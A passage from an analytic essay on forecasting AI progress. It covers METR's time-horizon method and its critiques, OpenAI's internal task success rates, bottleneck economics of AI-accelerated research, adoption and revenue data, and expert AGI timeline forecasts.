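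OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks during those five months, and its staff recorded 77% more working time on safety and alignment in September than in January. Without these changes, its index might have risen faster. Monthly scores would help to show whether progress sped up as agent use grew.

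## Trend lines and how far they can be extended

OpenAI's published success rates cover less than a year, which is too short to tell a lasting trend from a few good months. METR's time horizon series goes back to models from 2019, and many forecasts of fast progress rely on it. A forecaster has to know how METR calculates a horizon to extend the series sensibly. METR fits a curve with two parameters to get each horizon, and one parameter is much harder to estimate than the other.

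### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a skilled person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and a technical note from March 2026 describe the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to do each task against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt affects less, becomes the length of the task. If METR has no usable times, it relies on an estimate.
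2. The agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. In the notation of the March note, METR (2026), it simplifies to

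*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *p* = 0.8 gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's time horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These imply a slope of about 0.58 for the logistic curve relating success to the log of task length. On that curve, Opus 4.5 would succeed at about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. With a slope of 1 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would have been 72 minutes.

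The five hours in a five-hour horizon are the time that human professionals need for a task. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, as a freelancer or new hire would. Someone who knows the project would often finish much sooner, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can do whatever an employee does in five hours.

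### The series and its ceiling

The table shows METR's estimates for some leading models. The first five rows come from its January update, METR (2026). In March METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The last row includes the correction.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
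| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the January update, the doubling time is 196 days over the whole series (about 3.6-fold growth a year), 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold) and 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold).

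The choice of tasks affects these rates. In its January update, METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days (about 10-fold growth a year) on the old suite and 89 days (about 17-fold) on the expanded one.

By early 2026 METR's task suite was nearly too easy to measure the best models. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually solves. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so, as Lee explains, METR had little evidence for an upper bound on its horizon. A handful of tasks could therefore change the result substantially. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours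 to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few optimisation problems on which it had done very well. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues raised the upper limit of measurement with tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially on this suite, and that the doubling time on the original plot is four months. But longer tasks are harder to time. In the January suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 were estimates.

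### Whether progress has sped up

METR plots its horizons on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested in April whether a single straight line still fits. Epoch used four measures of progress:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI);
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon;
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks;
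- an index based on WeirdML, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a specific date. To compare them, Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, added one more data point and repeated the test. This is a better test than checking how well each curve fits past data, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

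The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. They arrived in late 2024, around the time developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for attempts that pass a check.

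WeirdML showed no acceleration, since a single line fitted its data best. Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on WeirdML's constrained conditions, but also notes that the roughly one year of data from before reasoning models may be too little to detect a change. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because answers can be verified. The acceleration may therefore be much weaker in other kinds of work.

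Two straight lines imply that progress sped up once and has been steady since, which leads to a very different forecast from a curve that keeps bending upwards. Epoch couldn't rule out such a curve, because several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines.

The ECI has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since late 2024. For scale, two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam describes a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The rule lets forecasters estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't tested, but it comes from METR's own measurements, so it doesn't independently confirm METR's trend. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models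 could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates assumed that the rule still held above METR's 16-hour limit, where nobody had tested it.

### The case for extending the line

METR's trend has held for about seven years, during which the best models went from completing tasks that take people a few seconds to tasks that take half a working day or more. Progress continued through changes in how developers train models, how large they make them and what tools they give them. METR has also found similar exponential growth in other domains, though the time horizons differ greatly between domains. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the idea to a separate benchmark and finds that a single exponential curve closely fits the results from June 2023 to February 2026. Language models estimated how long the tasks in that analysis would take people, so its trend deserves less weight than METR's.

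The original forecast was too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, and a seven-month doubling time would have raised that to about 3.3 hours a year later. METR measured 12 hours, and even the lower bound of its interval, 5 hours, is above the forecast.

Sceptical forecasts have sometimes held for only a few months. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, a reader commenting in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the *AI 2027* curve required 4 hours by the end of the year. The reader couldn't see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon by then. None did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours early in 2026. METR had changed its tasks and corrected its curve fitting between the two measurements, so some of the increase may come from those changes.

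People who expected faster progress have been wrong too, and so far the trend has been a better guide than most arguments that it was about to change. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably good arguments that the 50% horizon would reach 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon that month was just over 2 hours on the tasks METR used then. He estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, which was somewhat faster than before but not a very large jump.

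The table shows how time horizons would grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours at each of METR's three doubling times. A month here means 167 working hours, and a year means 2,000.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon of a month | 50% horizon of a year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The starting point is also uncertain. At a doubling time of 131 days, the dates come about five months later if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, and almost eleven months earlier if it was 66 hours. Every date for month-long tasks still falls within five years of the 2025 paper, as that paper predicted.

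A straight line could also underestimate progress. An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system is coming, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. AI that speeds up AI research could have the same effect. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation of the speed-up at Anthropic puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But forecasts depend heavily on how quickly growth would depart from a straight line, and there is very little data on this. In one version of the AI Futures Project's model, changing the single parameter that controls it moved the forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

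### Success half the time

A headline number based on 50% success is open to Marcus's complaint about unreliability. A contributor to the discussion of Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* explains that how much this matters depends on the user. A 50% success rate may be very useful to a researcher who checks everything and can discard the failures. A company that sends the output straight to customers needs a success rate somewhere between 95% and 99.9%.

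The horizons at high success rates are much shorter. On METR's curve for Opus 4.5, the 95% horizon is about 2 minutes and the 99% horizon about 7 seconds. METR doesn't publish such figures, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately.

METR replies that time horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown at similar rates, so horizons at higher success rates probably have too. If so, requiring a higher success rate only makes the forecast date later. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about 3.4 doublings below its 50% horizon, a delay of about 14 months if horizons double every four months.

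Another reply is that people don't succeed every time either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with the success rates of METR's human testers instead of a fixed percentage, and suggests that models will reach human-level horizons in about 2026–2027. METR gives these human success rates little weight because its testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks. A tester who gives up makes people look less capable than they are, so the date is probably too early. Measuring models against people is still sound, since nobody would expect a new employee to complete 99% of month-long projects without help.

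METR's claim that the 50% and 80% horizons grow together is true over several years but not over shorter periods. On the original tasks, the 50% horizon roughly tripled, from 92 minutes for o3 to 137 for GPT-5 and 289 for Opus 4.5. The 80% horizon rose by about a third across the same models, from 20 minutes to 25 and then 27.

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model that would fix the relationship between them. Suppose that in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake. Its chance of success then halves with every additional stretch of length *h*, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample does with every half-life:

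*p*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

The 80% horizon is then always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, since 0.5 to the power of 0.32 is 0.8. For Opus 4.5, that ratio would give an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure is 27 minutes, only 0.09 times the 50% horizon. The ratios for o3 and GPT-5 are 0.22 and 0.18.

The results for individual tasks are a better test. On METR's original measurements, GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes, so Ord's model gives it a 40–63% chance of success on any task between 90 minutes and three hours. If GPT-5 tried each of these tasks six times, it should get the same result every time on only 3–7% of them. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks and always failed on another third. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a lot in how hard they are for a language model. The failure rate could still be constant within each task, but if it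 varies between tasks, the ratio of 0.32 no longer holds for the whole suite.

The mismatch in the ratios is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's fitting method tends to make the curve too flat. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve treats such failures as almost impossible, so a few of them flatten the whole curve. METR tried refitting Opus 4.6's results as if it had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, since nobody doubts the model can do tasks that short. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, which raised the ratio from roughly 0.09 to more than 0.22.

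METR also tested a more general version of Ord's model, in which the failure rate can change during a task. This version predicted unseen results about as well as METR's curve. But Ord's simple model and METR's curve disagree widely at high success rates. Opus 4.5's 95% horizon is 21 minutes under the simple model and 2 minutes under METR's curve. A company that needs 95% reliability can't tell from this data which estimate is closer to the truth.

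### Who did the tasks, and which tasks

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's measurements are too flawed to support any forecast. The tasks are scored automatically, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. The environment changes only when the agent changes it, and the agent has nobody to coordinate or compete with. METR's original paper rated tasks by "messiness", meaning how closely they resembled real work, and no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result.

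Witkin also criticises METR's measurements of how long the tasks take humans. For the original suite, METR had only about three successful human attempts per task in the largest group of tasks, and it recruited the testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly, although it also offered bonuses for speed. Witkin estimates that about a third of the tasks in this group had public solutions, which could have been in models' training data.

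METR confirmed in its own analysis that the times are noisy. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimated lengths fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than METR estimated, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR says the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

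Errors like these affect the horizon much more than the doubling time. If every tester took twice as long as a typical engineer, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would still be correct. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by reanalysing METR's data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler had AI write practically all of the code, so the reanalysis is also an example of AI-assisted data analysis.

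An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, METR underestimates how long the long tasks take, and horizons have grown faster than it reports. If people drag out long tasks more than short ones, horizons have grown more slowly than METR reports.

Memorised solutions are a more serious worry, since later models are more likely to have been trained on them. METR found that leaving out its public tasks usually changes the 50% horizon by only 5–10%, with Opus 4.6 as the exception. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks. But METR counts far fewer tasks as public than Witkin does, so this check addresses only part of his objection.

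A developer can also raise a model's horizon without making the model more capable in general. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, mostly from cybersecurity contests, so a developer could have gained a much longer horizon by training its model for such contests. The larger suites make this harder, but the best models' horizons always depend on the longest tasks, which are the scarcest.

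Witkin is right that the horizon is a poor guide to what a model can do in an office. But his evidence doesn't show that the growth is an illusion, because agents could be much worse at messy tasks and still be improving at them at the same rate. To find out whether they are, somebody would have to measure their success on real work over time.

### A gap between tests and work

OpenAI's records do this, and Naam bases his argument on them and on Google's chart. His 80% horizon for OpenAI is 16 minutes, compared with 9 minutes for Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from the raw data to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons predicted from the ECI are 41 times as long as these for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

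Some of this gap was expected. METR had warned that an expert who knows a project may need only a tenth of the time that its testers take, so a task that OpenAI counts as one hour could count as ten hours in METR's suite. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Both figures in the comparison are also extrapolations. The benchmark-based horizon is almost 9 hours (33 times 16 minutes), while the longest 80% horizon in METR's series was about 4 hours. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also finds its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, and that people disagree about what this means.

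If the gap stays the same size, it only delays the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would be 20 months behind the benchmark. A forecast for the end of 2027 would come true in the second half of 2029.

A growing gap is a bigger problem, because it means that real work is improving more slowly. If the benchmark horizon doubles every *B* months and the gap doubles every *G* months, the horizon for real work doubles every *R* months, where

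1/*R* = 1/*B* − 1/*G*.

If the benchmark horizon doubles every four months and the ratio between it and the real horizon doubles every eight, the real horizon doubles every eight months. After two years, the benchmark horizon would be 64 times as long and the real one 8 times. Naam says the gap is in fact growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

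### Two readings of OpenAI's numbers

OpenAI gives success rates for tasks that take two to four hours and tasks that take four to eight hours, which is just enough data to fit METR's curve. The calculation below treats every task in the first group as 2.8 hours long and every task in the second as 5.7 hours long, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. The last three rows are calculated from the published rates, and OpenAI did not report them.

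| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Slope β | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about 5 months, which is close to METR's. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third over the same period, a doubling time of about 19 months. Both doubling times come from the same four percentages, so people can use the same data to argue for or against fast progress.

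The 80% horizon grew more slowly than the 50% horizon only because the slope changed. Success on the longer tasks rose almost as many percentage points as success on the shorter ones, from a much lower start, so the curve became flatter. On a flatter curve, tasks have to be much shorter for success to reach 80%. If the slope had stayed at 1.00, the 80% horizon would have grown exactly as fast as the 50% horizon and would have been 33 minutes in October.

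The 80% figures are very fragile because the shortest tasks in the calculation take two hours, and the curve has to be extended from there down to a quarter of an hour. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. At 37%, it would be less than 10 minutes, which is lower than in March. With the same changes, the 50% horizon would stay between 126 and 139 minutes. The March 50% horizon of 51 minutes is also an extrapolation, though a shorter one.

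If the benchmark doubling time is four months, the formula implies that the gap doubles every 20 months at 50% success and every five months at 80%. If both trends continued, OpenAI's agents would complete half of month-long tasks by about the spring of 2029 but wouldn't complete 80% of them until about 2041. The second date is too uncertain to use as a forecast, but it shows that the 50% trend is little help in predicting when an agent will become dependable.

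A flattening curve would make sense if many failures were unrelated to task length. A researcher may forget to mention a file, ask for something impossible or give the agent a broken tool, whether the task takes ten minutes or six hours. If such problems cause more than a fifth of all tasks to fail, no agent will reach an 80% success rate at any length. The 80% horizon could then jump within weeks once somebody fixes the tools or the agent learns to ask for the missing file. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove these failures, but neither his estimate nor the two success rates show how common they are. Failure rates on short tasks, broken down by cause, would help most here.

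The slope also affects how suddenly agents take over a given kind of task. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes METR's work as evidence that models gain abilities in surges, going from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years, and presents research that challenges this. On METR's curve, success at a fixed task rises from 10% to 90% over 6.3 doublings of the 50% horizon if the slope is 1.00, and over 9.6 doublings if it is 0.66. If the horizon doubles every five months, that takes 2.6 years or 4 years, respectively. Throughout that time the agent would be worth trying but too unreliable to leave alone, so its users would still need people who can check the work.

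## Economic models, adoption and expert forecasts

Even a perfectly reliable agent does only part of most jobs, and the parts left to people limit how much faster the whole job gets done. For example, a study might take ten weeks, with eight spent on coding and analysis and two on getting permission to use the data and agreeing on what to measure. If agents do the coding and analysis ten times as fast, the eight weeks shrink to 0.8 but the other two remain, so the study takes 2.8 weeks and is finished about 3.6 times as fast.

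In general, if AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times as fast. Here *s* is 0.8 and *k* is 10. Even instant analysis couldn't bring the study below two weeks, so the speed-up can never exceed 5. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

The formula also shows how change could come quickly. In the faster study, permissions and discussions take up 71% of the time, so speeding them up matters much more than before. If agents also handled half of that remainder, *s* would be 0.9 and the limit would rise from 5 to 10. If *s* reached 0.99, the limit would be 100. Much of the disagreement among economists is about whether the remainder will keep shrinking, and how fast.

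### Why the rest of the economy may not keep up

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied similar reasoning to the whole economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take over tasks that make up about 4.6% of the economy's work and cut their cost by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of only 0.66% over the decade.

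Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of models that are now very old, so larger inputs are worth trying. If AI halved the cost of 40% of all work, the formula gives 1/(0.6 + 0.2), or 25% more output for the same effort. Spread over ten years, that adds about 2.3% a year. This would be remarkable for a rich country, but a one-time 25% gain isn't on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. However, the calculation mostly leaves out new products and faster science, and Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI depends heavily on faster science.

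Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, describes production as a chain with weak links. Most goods need many different tasks, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. In this model, if writing software were 2% of the economy's work, free and unlimited software would raise total output by only about 2% (1/0.98). Jones thinks AI may eventually have enormous effects, but that weak links could delay them for a long time.

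*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains why the remaining steps are slow to change, distinguishing between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Factories gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt them around many small motors. A hospital or bank that wants to hand work to agents may similarly have to change who is responsible for errors and how it trains junior staff. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) argues that even a record on METR's tests won't by itself persuade American companies to give agents control.

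### When AI speeds up its own development

The argument for fast change is that better AI will shrink the share of work still left to people. If agents speed up AI research, the next models can take over more steps, including some that now hold the research back. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this feedback must be for the acceleration to sustain itself, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds more researchers, training compute or other outside inputs.

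Full automation of AI research isn't enough for this, because ideas may become harder to find faster than the automated researchers improve. What matters is how much of an improvement in one generation of models carries over to the next:

1. A better model makes research more productive. Call the gain *e* for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
2. More productive research raises algorithmic efficiency, which means that reaching a given level of capability takes less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more research effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year.
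3. Greater efficiency makes the next model better. Judging by how scores rise with computing power, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points.

The strength of the loop is the product of the three steps, 1 × *e* × 6.5, which exceeds 1 when *e* is more than about 15%. At that threshold, one extra ECI point raises research productivity enough to produce another full point through the feedback alone. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach the threshold.

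To roughly estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

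A loop below the self-sustaining threshold could still more than double the pace of progress in this simplified version of the model. At 9%, one extra point leads to 0.585 of another point, which leads to 0.34, and so on. The series adds up to about 2.4 points.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold from a different model. Its "recursive reproduction number" compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. As with an infection, the effects grow from one round to the next if the number is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. The paper notes that AI development could cross this threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can also be rapid below it.

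### How an acceleration could stall

The bottleneck formula also applies within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm with two necessary parts. If the two parts use equal amounts of computing power and AI makes one infinitely efficient, the whole algorithm becomes only twice as efficient. Progress then stalls unless AI can improve the other part. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast by using the chip better.

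*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents to orchard robots that so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. That would fit the agents' small gains in the NanoGPT trial. Other limits could come from a shortage of data or from algorithms that work well only with more training compute. In a July note on the research, two of the researchers write that the evidence for any of these limits isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration (METR, 2026). They also call their calibration "very loose."

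Even a self-sustaining acceleration might stay within a narrow range of work. To sustain it, AI only has to get better at the tasks that improve algorithms, and many of those are verifiable. Negotiating with suppliers or running a clinic requires other abilities, for which good training data may be scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. In that case, AI could become transformative in the narrower sense while most of the economy changed slowly.

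The two kinds of progress are still connected, because a company whose models earn more money can buy more chips and data to improve its next models. This economic loop is slower than the research loop, but it could relieve some of the bottlenecks. Politics could slow both loops. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

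### What the November evidence changes

METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled strengthens the feedback argument, but it doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. In the simplified model, a feedback loop with half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration would also double the pace (1/(1 − 0.5) = 2). The definition also holds outside inputs fixed, but the companies were adding them quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If increases like this caused much of the acceleration, progress could slow once they level off.

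Anthropic's staff polls give a newer, though still weak, estimate of *e*. Users of the most capable internal model reported twice the productivity gain that staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At the threshold of 15% per ECI point, productivity doubles in about five points. Outsiders don't know how far apart the two models are, but if the gap is less than five points, the self-reports now imply a loop above the threshold.

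The November evidence is harder to reconcile with strong bottlenecks inside the laboratories. Earlier in the year, Todd calculated that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up AI progress by only about 1.2 times, because research also needs computing power. In the bottleneck formula, this implies that human labour makes up about 44% of the work, so speeding up that labour alone could make progress at most 1.8 times as fast. METR's central estimates imply that AI use already contributes about 1.8x at Anthropic. If they are right, agents must be speeding up more of the work than that 44%, for instance by helping researchers waste fewer experiments. The low end of METR's range, about 1.24x, would still be consistent with Todd's numbers.

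For the economy as a whole, the new evidence makes Acemoglu's inputs look too low but doesn't affect his method. OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without help, which is far beyond what the models he considered could do. The evidence changes little for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected models to improve quickly and organisations to change slowly. OpenAI's researchers adopted agents within months, but they work almost entirely on computers, at a company that makes the agents and pays for nearly unlimited use. Data on ordinary firms would be a better test of the argument that organisations change slowly.

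### Who uses AI, and what it earns

In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If the share keeps rising by the same number of points, half of all firms will use AI by about the spring of 2031. If it keeps growing by the same percentage, it will reach half about two years earlier. Both projections are based on only eight months of data. The survey also gives a corner shop the same weight as a large bank, and a firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot the same weight as one that has rebuilt its operations around agents.

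Use has grown faster among large firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of all respondents reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has little reason to play down the benefits. The gains could still have grown, because a firm whose gain rose from 0.1% of earnings to 5% would count the same in both years.

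Cunningham and colleagues cite a larger survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI hadn't affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. That is more than twice what Acemoglu predicted for a whole decade, but still too small to see easily in national statistics.

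AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than these surveys would suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold. Using Epoch AI's data, Todd reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. He puts Anthropic alone at about $65 billion in September.

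These figures are less solid than company accounts. Annualised revenue usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so one unusually good month can inflate it. Many of the figures also come from unnamed sources. In late September Axios reported that OpenAI's recurring revenue was close to $70 billion a year, while reports from mid-August had put it just over $40 billion. The company may have grown that fast, or the reports may have counted different things. Anthropic will have to publish audited accounts once it sells shares to the public, which should resolve some of the uncertainty.

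Revenue can overstate the value of AI to customers, because they can be wrong about what they get for their money. For example, a company may buy agents for its whole staff because its competitors have done so. Revenue can also understate that value, since a user may get much more from a chatbot than it costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots. The answers implied that users benefited by much more than the companies earned. Most of that benefit doesn't appear in GDP.

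Revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of the American economy, and part of it comes from abroad. If revenue kept growing 4.7-fold a year, it would reach about $10 trillion by mid-2029, roughly a third of the present American economy, which would clearly be transformative in the economic sense. If it doubled each year, it would reach $800 billion, which would look like the rise of another very large industry. Three more years of growth at last year's 4.7-fold rate is a lot to assume, especially because the companies need chips and power stations to serve new customers.

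### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refer to AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. But forecasters define AGI so differently that a predicted date means little without the definition behind it.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events in general. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to be better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. The panel's median dates for AGI are conditional on this happening, so someone who held exactly these views would give a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5)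 of AGI by the median year.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has two well-known questions. The easier one, on "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to pass a handful of specific tests, including an exam and a video game. The harder one also requires robotic skill, such as assembling a model car from its instructions, but neither question requires any change in the economy.

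The AI Futures Project mostly forecasts the automation of AI companies. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe weaknesses in their earlier method, which extrapolated METR's time horizon to this milestone. Nobody knows how long the horizon would need to be, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

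In August they therefore added two other methods, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. They prefer the second, in which they track the speed-up minus 1 and estimate how often that number doubles. If AI now makes programmers 1.5 times as fast as they would be without it, and the number doubles every six months, it rises from 0.5 to 4 in a year and a half, which makes programmers five times as fast as without AI. The method requires knowing the current speed-up, which METR has struggled to measure.

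| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Better than 90% of professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs, if it happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | Median 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI | October 2032 |
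| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that a company would keep over its entire human research staff, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |

The first five forecasts predate METR's report on Anthropic, and only the last takes it into account. The AI Futures Project's condition matters more than it did a year ago because OpenAI has paused training several times and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for slower development.

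The blogger thezvi, who collected reactions to METR's report, is somewhat more cautious than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He also quotes Todd's extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, in which Claude leads the research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

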